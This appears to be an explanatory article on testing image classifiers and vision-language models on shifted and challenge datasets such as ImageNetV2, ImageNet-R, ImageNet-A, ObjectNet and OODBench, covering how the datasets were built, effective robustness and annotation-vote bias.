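# Testing vision models on shifted and challenge datasets

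## Testing a vision model on images unlike its training images

An image classifier is a program that names the thing in a picture, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Developers make one by training a neural network on a large set of labelled pictures, called the training set. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Developers then measure the classifier's accuracy on a held-out test set of labelled pictures not used in training. Many papers on image recognition now also measure accuracy on pictures that differ from the training pictures in some known way, such as sketches, blurred copies, or photographs that earlier models got wrong. Accuracy usually falls on these pictures, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the drop.

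For each picture, the classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which that answer matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes.

### ImageNet, the standard case

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, filed under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. A yearly competition that began in 2010 used part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version now called ImageNet-1k, which has not changed since 2012. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels private, so most researchers use the validation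 images as their test set. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the VGG paper, already did so for most of its experiments. "ImageNet accuracy" with no qualifier nearly always means top-1 accuracy on the validation images.

The organisers found candidate pictures by searching for class names and their synonyms on image search engines in several languages. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture contained the object, and kept a picture only if a convincing majority agreed. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The list of classes is lopsided, with dog breeds making up 120 of the 1,000.

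The winning entry's top-5 error on this benchmark fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. By then people had begun to call the best classifiers "superhuman". This was true on the contest's own images, but the results didn't show how well the classifiers would do on others.

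### What a held-out score assumes

A model's score on held-out images estimates its accuracy on future images only if both sets come from the same distribution, meaning a source that yields the same kinds of picture in the same proportions. Researchers call such a test set in-distribution (ID). ImageNet meets this condition because its organisers gathered the validation and test images by the same method as the training images, then split them at random between validation and test. Under this assumption, the score is an ordinary sample estimate, and a model that gets 76% of 50,000 images right has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't indicate how accurate the model will be on images from another source.

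The assumption fails in practice with wildlife cameras. Biologists leave heat- or motion-triggered cameras at fixed spots and want a classifier to sort the huge numbers of pictures they collect. They can label pictures from a few spots, but they need the classifier to work at spots where they have labelled nothing. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, recreated this situation with 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures taken at ten of the locations on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same ten locations on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine new locations. Although the region and the species were the same, top-1 error was 20.83% at the familiar locations and 41.08% at the new ones.

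Testing only at the familiar locations would have led one to expect about one mistake in five, but at new locations the model made about two in five. For the familiar-location test, Beery and colleagues interleaved the training and test days, because splitting the data at a single date had introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and animals, so training and test images differed even at the same location. Whether a test set is in-distribution depends on choices like this.

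### Why training produces such failures

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the network f that makes the average error on the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula has no term for why an answer is right. If a feature of the training images helps predict the label, using it lowers the average loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with the object. Plain ERM is the baseline that most special methods for making models more robust have to beat.

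A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Cows are a common example, since most photographs of cows also contain grass. Beery and colleagues gave a commercial labelling service three pictures of cows. It labelled the one in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For the two by the sea, its top five labels included water, beach and, once, "mammal", but not "cow". *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet classifiers similarly associate snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. An ID test set cannot expose a model's reliance on these correlations, because they hold in the test images too.

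Background probably also accounts for some of the wildlife-camera network's failure at new locations. A fixed camera photographs almost the same background every time, so a network can learn the background along with the animal. When Beery and colleagues retrained the network using only pictures that contained an animal, error on whole pictures stayed close to the earlier figures, at 19.06% for familiar locations and 41.04% for new ones. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, error fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping cut the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, but error was still more than twice as high at new locations. Cropping doesn't change the lighting or camera type, which also vary between locations.

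Zero-shot classifiers such as CLIP are not trained on the benchmark at all. CLIP learns from a very large collection of images paired with text. It turns images and text into lists of numbers of the same length, and training brings matching pairs close together in what Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, calls a shared space. To classify an image, the user writes a short description of each class ("a photo of a cow") and picks the class whose description is nearest to the image. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), argues that such a model should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in one dataset, since it never trained on that dataset. This seems right for patterns specific to ImageNet, but it is less convincing for patterns common across web photos, such as cows appearing on grass. Vo warns that web-scale image-text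 data can itself encourage spurious correlations. ImageNet is "in-distribution" for a zero-shot model only by convention, because it is the reference dataset that other models trained on.

### What can differ between two test sets

A shifted test set has the same task and labels as the ID test set, but its images were collected, rendered or altered differently. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if existing images were modified to test robustness. ImageNet-C is synthetic because it adds noise, blur and simulated weather to the ImageNet validation images, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R, which contains images of paintings, toys, embroidery and the like, is natural in this sense because its creators collected the images without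 altering them.

Researchers classify these datasets differently. Taori and colleagues treat ImageNetV2, which tried to repeat the collection of the original test set, as a natural shift, but Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, list it as in-distribution. They also list ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, as a synthetic shift, while Taori and colleagues discuss it alongside the natural ones. Two papers that both report "accuracy under natural shift" may therefore have averaged over different datasets.

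A change in the images is also easy to mix up with a change in how often each class appears. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ

where p is the share of test images that belong to a class and a is the model's accuracy on that class. Suppose a model gets 95% of coyotes right and 70% of bobcats. On a test set that is four-fifths coyotes it scores 90%. On one that is four-fifths bobcats it scores 75%, although every coyote and every bobcat looks just as it did before. A drop like this comes entirely from the p's, and says nothing about unfamiliar scenery. Beery and colleagues considered the possibility for their own data. They found the overall mix of species similar at familiar and new locations, and concluded that it probably did not account for the loss.

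Some test images show things outside the model's list of classes. A classifier with 1,000 outputs will name one of its 1,000 classes for any picture, so it cannot be right about a picture of something else; at best, it can assign low confidence to its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues built a separate dataset for this case, ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 images from outside the 1,000 classes, including a *Tyrannosaurus rex* that looks a lot like ImageNet's triceratops. They measure how well the model's confidence separates unknown things from known ones, rather than its accuracy. This is a different task, called out-of-distribution detection. People use the abbreviation "OOD" for both this task and shifted test sets, which often causes confusion.

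The distinction between new conditions and new classes matters when a dataset combines the two. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tests wildlife classifiers in a new region that also has species absent from the training data. A low score could come from the unfamiliar landscapes or the new species, and a single accuracy figure can't separate these causes. From here on, "shifted test set" means one in which every image belongs to a class the model was trained on.

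### Test sets that cover only some of the classes

Many shifted test sets leave out most of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a standard network misclassified, has 200 classes, and so does ImageNet-R. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the classes in ImageNet-A so that mistakes would be plainly bad ones. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle shows a fault in a classifier much more clearly than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also dropped classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee", and dropped "iPod" because iPods had changed in appearance since 2012. For ImageNet-R, the supply of pictures also mattered. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, note that artistic versions of strawberries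 are easier to find than artistic versions of radiators, and that annotators could hardly be expected to tell the two terriers apart in a cartoon.

Accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is the wrong baseline for a test set that covers only some of them. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network widely used in this literature, has a top-1 accuracy of 36.1% on ImageNet-R, which covers 200 classes. That is 56 points below the 92.1% it scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Comparing it with the 1,000-class accuracy of about 76% would understate the drop by 16 points, because ImageNet-R excludes the hard classes. Taori and colleagues therefore compute ID accuracy on the matching classes for each shifted test set, and the CLIP paper does the same.

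Testers also have to choose which answers the model may give. ResNet-50 scores 1,000 classes for each image, but only 200 of them could be correct for an ImageNet-R image. Testers usually ignore the other 800 and take the highest-scoring of the 200 as the model's answer. Taori and colleagues did this for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does it for ImageNet-R and the matching ImageNet photographs.

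Restricting a model's answers from 1,000 classes to 200 that include the true class can raise its accuracy but never lower it. If the true class has the highest of all 1,000 scores, it also has the highest of the 200, so every correct answer stays correct. Wrong answers can become correct. For example, if a drawing of a strawberry gets its highest score for "radiator" and its second highest for "strawberry", removing "radiator" from the list makes the model's answer correct. The accuracy of random guessing also rises, from 0.1% to 0.5%.

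Restricting the answers is fair if the same restriction applies to both the shifted and the ordinary images. If a researcher restricts them only on the shifted images, the measured drop in accuracy will be too small. A restricted score also somewhat overestimates accuracy in real use, where the classifier can't rule out 800 classes in advance.

### Two models, two test sets

With the classes and the allowed answers matched, one can put two accuracies side by side. Taori and colleagues give a small invented example.

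| | ID accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Model B is better if "better" means giving more correct answers. It leads by ten points on the ordinary images and by one point on the shifted images, so it also leads on any mixture of the two. The one-point lead is somewhat uncertain, because on a test set of 10,000 images each of the two shifted scores would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Even so, someone choosing between the models for practical use would have little reason to prefer A.

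Taori and colleagues call model A more robust because it loses much less accuracy under the shift. Its error rate rises from 20% to 25%, while model B's rises from 10% to 24%. Model B's ten-point advantage on ordinary images shrinks to one point on the shifted images.

Blaming a model for a drop in accuracy on shifted images assumes that people can still recognise the objects in them. Taori and colleagues defend this assumption for ImageNetV2 by citing an experiment in which people did about equally well on the original and new images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%.

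Even with fair images, the size of the drop alone is a poor measure of robustness. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores 0.1% on both test sets, so its accuracy doesn't drop, but it isn't usefully robust. To judge B, we also need to know how far an *ordinary* model with 90% ID accuracy falls on the same shifted images. If such models typically score 70%, B has held up unusually well despite its 14-point drop, but if they typically score 84%, something is wrong with B. Taori and colleagues propose a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy.

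## How shifted test sets became standard in papers

Computing effective robustness requires scores from many models on the same shifted images. Before about 2019, very few shifted test sets had such scores. A typical paper reported the error on its benchmark's own held-out images, and readers ranked models by that one number.

### From one number to several

Torralba and Efros objected to this habit in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They trained car and person classifiers on each of several popular datasets, then tested every classifier on all of the datasets. Accuracy was usually highest on the dataset a classifier was trained on and fell, often steeply, on the others. A held-out score therefore partly measured familiarity with one dataset's style of photograph. Few papers made cross-dataset testing routine, probably in part because the datasets of the time shared so few classes.

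ImageNet removed that obstacle. Once many groups had released classifiers trained on the same 1,000 classes, anyone who collected new pictures of those classes could test all the classifiers without retraining them. ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and the first version of ImageNet-A all appeared in 2019, and ImageNet-R followed in 2020. At first, researchers used these datasets mainly to show how fragile good classifiers were, as with ResNet-50's low score on ImageNet-R.

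The 2021 CLIP paper used the same sets to show a model's strength. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that CLIP, with no training on ImageNet's labels, matched a supervised ResNet at 76.2% on ImageNet and surpassed it on several robustness benchmarks. ImageNet accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. The CLIP paper covered seven natural shifts, including ObjectNet and two sets of video frames, and made them one of its main results. Researchers still argue about how much of CLIP's lead came from its training data, but from then on a group of shifted sets was a normal part of presenting a general-purpose image model.

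### The four-set protocol

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the user words the class descriptions. Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduced a method called CoOp that learns the wording instead. The description of class y becomes

t(y) = [p₁, …, p_M, e_y]

where e_y stands for the class name and p₁ to p_M are lists of numbers that take the place of words like "a photo of a". CLIP then matches images to these descriptions as usual. Training changes only the p's, usually on about 16 labelled images per class, and leaves CLIP itself alone.

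Fitting a prompt to a few ImageNet photographs takes little compute, but the prompt may then suit ImageNet photographs and little else, losing the robustness that made CLIP attractive. The CoOp paper tested for this by fitting the prompt on ImageNet and then, with no further changes, measuring accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. All four use ImageNet's classes, so the learned prompt carries over directly.

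Later prompt-tuning papers adopted the protocol, and concern about shifted data also influenced the design of new methods. *Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025) reports that CoCoOp, which makes the prompt depend on the image, was developed after CoOp was found to generalise poorly to out-of-distribution data. Test-time prompt tuning then removed the need for labelled training images. For each test image, it makes many altered copies, discards those for which CLIP's predictions have low confidence, and adjusts the prompt so that the average prediction on the rest becomes more confident. The same four sets remained the usual test even though this procedure doesn't require ImageNet.

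Researchers also used the four sets to study other questions. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a classifier could become robust with only a few million training images. They cited the CLIP paper as precedent for using the four sets, and cut the sets down to fit a 100-class version of ImageNet. Their scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only the 35 of those classes that occur in both sets.

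Papers from 2026 still use ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, ran more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP during testing, and their "natural shifts" are these four sets. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, study calibration, meaning whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. They put their results on the four sets in the supplement, which suggests that these are a check readers expect rather than a finding. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, try to predict which of a classifier's answers are wrong, and they use only ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R from the four, along with ObjectNet and ImageNet-C.

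### What recent image models report

Developers of general-purpose image models have settled on similar, though not identical, tables of results. These models, called backbones, turn a picture into a list of numbers that other systems build on. Among three examples from 2025, *SigLIP 2* and *Perception Encoder* describe models trained on images with text, as CLIP was, while *DINOv3* describes one trained on images alone.

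*DINOv3* also compares all three using the same procedure, linear probing, which keeps the backbone unchanged and trains a simple linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's training images. The paper chooses the settings on ImageNet's validation images, then tests the classifier on seven other datasets. Researchers used the validation images as their test set for years, but now use them for tuning and do more of their testing on other datasets.

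The scores below are for the largest model of each family in that comparison. The last column lists the papers that omit the set from their main robustness or classification results.

| Test set | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP 2 | Left out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 88.4% | 89.3% | 89.1% | none |
| ImageNet ReaL | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.5% | *Perception Encoder* |
| ImageNetV2 | 81.4% | 81.6% | 81.6% | none |
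| ImageNet-R | 91.1% | 92.2% | 92.2% | *SigLIP 2* |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 71.3% | 71.9% | 71.8% | *SigLIP 2* |
| ImageNet-A | 86.9% | 89.0% | 84.6% | *SigLIP 2* |
| ObjectNet | 79.0% | 80.2% | 78.6% | none |
| ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) | 19.6 | 22.7 | 30.0 | *Perception Encoder*, *SigLIP 2* |

ImageNet ReaL isn't a shifted set. It keeps the original validation images and replaces their labels with more careful ones.

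Several of these sets have little left to measure at this level. The three models are within 0.1 points of each other on ReaL and within 0.2 on ImageNetV2, where sampling error alone is about 0.8 points. The best of the three scores on ImageNet-R, 92.2%, matches ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. ViT-22B, an older supervised model, reaches 94.3% on ImageNet-R, although *DINOv3* says that ViT-22B was evaluated under a somewhat different protocol. On ImageNet-A, the best model scores 89.0%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score roughly 90%.

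Sketch and ObjectNet leave more room for improvement. But the three models are within 0.6 points of each other on Sketch, and it's hard to know how much of the remaining 28% error could be eliminated, since some of the drawings may be ambiguous. ImageNet-C separates the three models best, with errors from 19.6 to 30.0, and two of the three papers omit it.

Shifted sets can still show progress that ImageNet accuracy barely reflects. Between DINOv2 and DINOv3, accuracy on the ImageNet validation images rose by 1.1 points, from 87.3% to 88.4%, while it rose by 10 points on ImageNet-R and 12.6 on ObjectNet. The same happens in object detection, where a model must draw a box around each object as well as name it. *DINOv3* reports a score of 65.6 on the standard COCO benchmark, 0.3 points above a competing system built on Perception Encoder. On COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds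 of shift, the lead is 2.4 points.

However, the best score depends heavily on the evaluation procedure. In the table above, SigLIP 2 gets 78.6% on ObjectNet. *SigLIP 2* reports 88.0% for a model of the same size used as a zero-shot classifier, even though its ImageNet accuracy is lower that way (85.0% against 89.1%). Fitting a classifier to ImageNet photographs may have lowered accuracy on ObjectNet's odd viewpoints, and the two tests may also have allowed different lists of answers. Because the procedures differ, the two ObjectNet scores do not belong in the same ranking.

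*Perception Encoder* reports a "robustness" score of 86.6%, its average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the ImageNet validation set. In-distribution accuracy therefore makes up one sixth of the score. The developers also used this average to tune their training recipe, so the shifted sets have started to become tuning targets, as the ImageNet validation set did before them. For instance, raising the image resolution late in training added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on the average.

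### Models that answer questions about images

Many current systems take an image and a question and reply in text. They have no fixed list of classes, and their developers often don't disclose the training data, so it is hard to establish whether a test image differs from the training images. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using other models to identify unusual cases.

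The benchmark draws on four existing collections of labelled images. COCO and LVIS contain everyday scenes, while nuScenes and Cityscapes contain street views for self-driving car research. Each test item pairs an image with an object category. Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well the category matches the image. A model flags the pair if the score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher. Pairs flagged by both models form the hard group, and pairs flagged by only one form the simple group. People then inspect a sample. The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard.

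For each pair, the model answers two questions, "Does this image contain a [class]?" and the same question with "not" in it. The correct answers are opposites, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. Lin and colleagues tested ten models and compared each model's accuracy on the flagged pairs with its accuracy on pairs the screen had not flagged, which they call in-distribution.

| Model | Not flagged | Simple | Hard |
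|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
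| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

Accuracy on the hard group is between 21.6 and 33.2 points lower, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Lin and colleagues write that every model's accuracy falls from the unflagged pairs to the simple group and again to the hard one, but in their table Qwen2.5-VL scores four points higher on the hard group than on the simple one. The ten models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

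The drops are large, but they may not measure a shift. The flagged and unflagged pairs come from the same photo collections and are separated by whether they were hard for CLIP and BLIP-2, so OODBench is a challenge dataset with a failure screen. Lin and colleagues offer independent evidence that the flagged pairs are unusual. They estimated how far pairs chosen in the same way overlap with the training data of open models, and the overlap was within their 5% limit for 49 of 50 models. They also cite the drop in accuracy, which is much weaker evidence because a screen for hard cases will produce a drop whether or not the cases are unfamiliar. A small or half-hidden bicycle is hard to spot even in a photograph very like the training images. Human accuracy on the same pairs would help to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity.

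The number of screening models matters more than which ones are used. Swapping CLIP and BLIP-2 for two other image-text models changed the accuracy of four tested systems by at most 2.2 points on the COCO images. The tested systems scored highest with one screening model and clearly lower with two, and most recovered somewhat with three. Lin and colleagues chose two, arguing that this comes closest to what is truly unfamiliar to large models. This setting also produces the largest drop for most of the systems.

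The wording of the question also affects accuracy. When the testers asked the models to reason step by step, Gemini's accuracy on the hard group rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on the unflagged pairs fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. An ImageNet classifier has no equivalent of prompt wording, and a single score per model does not show its effect.

### Why the same sets stay in use

A test set is likely to last if people can download it freely, if it uses labels that existing models already predict, and if earlier papers give scores to compare with. Each paper that reports scores on a test set gives later papers more reason to use it. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced SigLIP, reported zero-shot classification on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ReaL and ObjectNet. Two years later, *SigLIP 2* reported results on the same four, so that readers could compare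 the new models with their predecessors. *DINOv3* also included the scores of older supervised models, but cautioned that they were not directly comparable.

Keeping a suite fixed is useful because it lets readers compare models across years. The main table in *SigLIP 2* compares the 2021 CLIP with the 2025 models on the same test sets. Between CLIP's ViT-L/14 and the largest SigLIP 2, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.0% on ImageNet and from 69.9% to 88.0% on ObjectNet. Readers couldn't make this comparison if each paper had picked its own shifted images. A fixed suite also makes it harder for developers to report only the shifts their model handles well, though this protection is partial while one paper reports three extra sets and another reports seven.

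Even when papers test the same model on the same images, their scores don't always match. The original CLIP ViT-B/16 has a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 68.3% in *SigLIP 2* and 66.7% in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, probably because the testers worded the class descriptions differently. The 1.6-point gap is as large as the improvement from some adaptation methods. Rerunning every method in one codebase, as Huang and colleagues did, is much safer than copying scores from other papers.

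The stronger objection to a fixed suite is that people stop looking at anything outside it. Huang and colleagues observe that new adaptation methods typically claim progress on a limited set of benchmarks. They ran each method on the four standard sets and also on ImageNet-C, and their results show what a limited set can miss.

| Method | Average of V2, A, R and Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
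| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPS | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| R-TPT | 59.6% | 4.5% |
| BATCLIP | 57.5% | 30.9% |

R-TPT looks like a modest improvement over plain CLIP on the four sets, but it almost stops working on corrupted images. This failure may be partly due to the reimplementation, but a paper that reported only the usual four sets would not have shown it. BATCLIP gains almost nothing on the four sets and is the best of all the tested methods on corruptions. Feuer and colleagues warn that an average over four sets, a measure they use themselves, can also hide differences among the sets.

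Relying on ImageNet's labels also keeps other problems out of these tables. Medical scans are missing, as is the wildlife-camera problem, because its classes are different and its training images come from particular cameras. When ImageNet labels are attached to pictures from a quite different source, scores can be much lower. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, at many income levels. The SigLIP 2 paper matched 96 of its topics to ImageNet classes and tested models on the resulting 21,000 images. A mid-sized SigLIP 2 model that scores 82.5% on ImageNet and 83.0% on ObjectNet scored 55.2% there. Some of the shortfall may come from imperfect matching of topics to classes, but the gap is far larger than any the same model shows on the standard sets in the paper.

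Papers can keep the fixed test sets for comparison and add at least one that resembles the model's intended use. *SigLIP 2* adds Dollar Street, but reports it under cultural diversity, several pages after the main classification table.

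## Test sets made by new collection or by altering images

The meaning of a drop in accuracy on a shifted test set depends on where the images came from and how its makers chose them. For the five sets below, the makers did not use a model's mistakes to choose images.

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | How the images differ from ImageNet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | newer photographs, collected in nearly the same way |
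| ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 show ImageNet classes | 113 | household objects in varied rooms, positions and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white drawings |
| ImageNet-C | 3.75 million | 1,000 | the validation images with noise, blur and other damage |

### Repeating the original collection

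By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade choosing model designs by their scores on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The designs might have come to suit those particular images, a problem called adaptive overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could and running existing models on the new images.

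Nearly all of ImageNet's validation images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whereas its training images come from several search engines. The two sets are therefore only roughly alike, but the difference has little effect on accuracy. When Recht and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on held-out parts of the training set, its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6%, compared with 92.5% on the validation images.

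The candidate images came from Flickr searches for the WordNet synonyms of each class, starting with photographs from the year after ImageNet's July 2012 release. The searches sorted results by upload date rather than relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models classify easily. They yielded 208,145 candidates.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 pictures and a definition of the class, and ticked the pictures that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Each grid included some original validation images, so the same workers rated both old and new pictures.

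To build the main version of the new set, Recht and colleagues sorted each class's rated validation images into five bins by selection frequency, then drew ten new pictures for each class in the same proportions. For example, if 40% of the goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that bin. They then checked every picture by hand over 33 rounds, replacing wrong labels and near-duplicates. The new labels may well be cleaner than the old ones. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judge about 12% of the old labels incorrect.

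Model accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error is at most about one point for 10,000 images, so it can't explain the drop. Hand-checking the images raised accuracy by about four points, so it can't explain the drop either. The remaining explanations are adaptive overfitting or some systematic difference between the old and new images.

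Overfitting should hurt later models more, because their designers had more chances to tune on the old images. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Across their models, the two accuracies followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 60% accuracy on the old images would get about 46% on the new ones, a drop of nearly 14 points, while a model with 80% would get about 69%, a drop of 11. The ranking of models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

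They built two other versions from the same candidates, with different rules for choosing the ten pictures per class. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) tested one ResNet-50 on all three versions, and the last column below gives the network's accuracy on each.

| Version | Rule for choosing pictures | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
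| MatchedFrequency | same spread of frequencies as the validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points | 63.3% |
| Threshold0.7 | frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | 72.7% |
| TopImages | highest frequencies available | 0.93 | +2.1 points | 78.1% |

All three versions of ImageNetV2 consist of hand-checked Flickr photographs, but accuracy differs by about 14 points depending on which version is used. That difference is as wide as the range among nearly all the convolutional networks (the dominant design of the time) that Recht and colleagues tested. Results labeled "ImageNetV2" are usually for MatchedFrequency, the only version designed to reproduce the validation set.

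### How noisy votes made ImageNetV2 harder

The original validation images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below MatchedFrequency's 0.73, so by that measure the new pictures were no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the measure was misleading, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept a picture.

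Suppose eight of ten annotators accept an image. Its observed score is 0.8, but its true rate, meaning the share of all possible annotators who would accept it, may be higher or lower. The best guess depends on the pool it came from. Say that true rates in one pool follow a Beta(8,2) distribution and those in another follow Beta(5,5). A Beta(α,β) distribution covers the values from 0 to 1 and has mean α/(α+β), so the pools average 0.80 and 0.50. If k of n annotators accept an image, its expected true rate is

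(α + k) / (α + β + n)

For the first pool this is (8 + 8)/(8 + 2 + 10) = 0.80, and for the second it is (5 + 8)/(5 + 5 + 10) = 0.65. The two images have the same score, but the one from the weaker pool is more likely to be a mediocre picture that its ten annotators happened to accept unusually often. More votes reduce the problem but don't remove it. If 32 of 40 annotators accept each image, the expected rates are 0.80 and 0.74.

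Annotators had already screened ImageNet's validation images once, so those images resemble the first pool, while the Flickr candidates resemble the second. Matching the two sets of images by observed score therefore puts harder pictures into the new set.

Engstrom and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in a simple model. If the candidates' true rates follow Beta(α,β) and the validation images' follow Beta(α+1,β), then after matching on n votes, a share n/(n+α+β) of the new set is distributed like the validation images and the rest like the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the share distributed like the unfiltered candidates is 4/14, or about 29%.

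The original votes could not reveal the bias, because Recht and colleagues had used the same votes to choose the pictures. A picture chosen because of lucky votes kept its inflated score. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image, the order reversed, with the validation images averaging 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are well above the earlier ones, probably because they paid workers more and hired only those with good records. The workers couldn't tell which set a picture came from, so the changes in pay and hiring should not have affected the difference much.

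The bias also shows up in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original votes per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes was causing it.

To estimate the drop without the bias, they reweighted the new pictures so that their selection frequencies matched those of the validation images. Doing this directly with the 40 votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 votes give a noisy estimate, they also tried two corrections. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true rates brought it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. By all three estimates, the matching accounts for at least half of the original drop.

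Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also come from the collection process. The correction doesn't account for differences in how strict annotators are, and some accept nearly everything. The old images have also passed two sets of annotators, years apart, while the new ones have passed only one.

The correction also lowers the slope of the line, from 1.13 in Engstrom and colleagues' own fit to 1.01 ± 0.09. The evidence that better models lose less accuracy on the new pictures is therefore weak. Later models still show no sign of losing more, so the case against strong adaptive overfitting largely holds.

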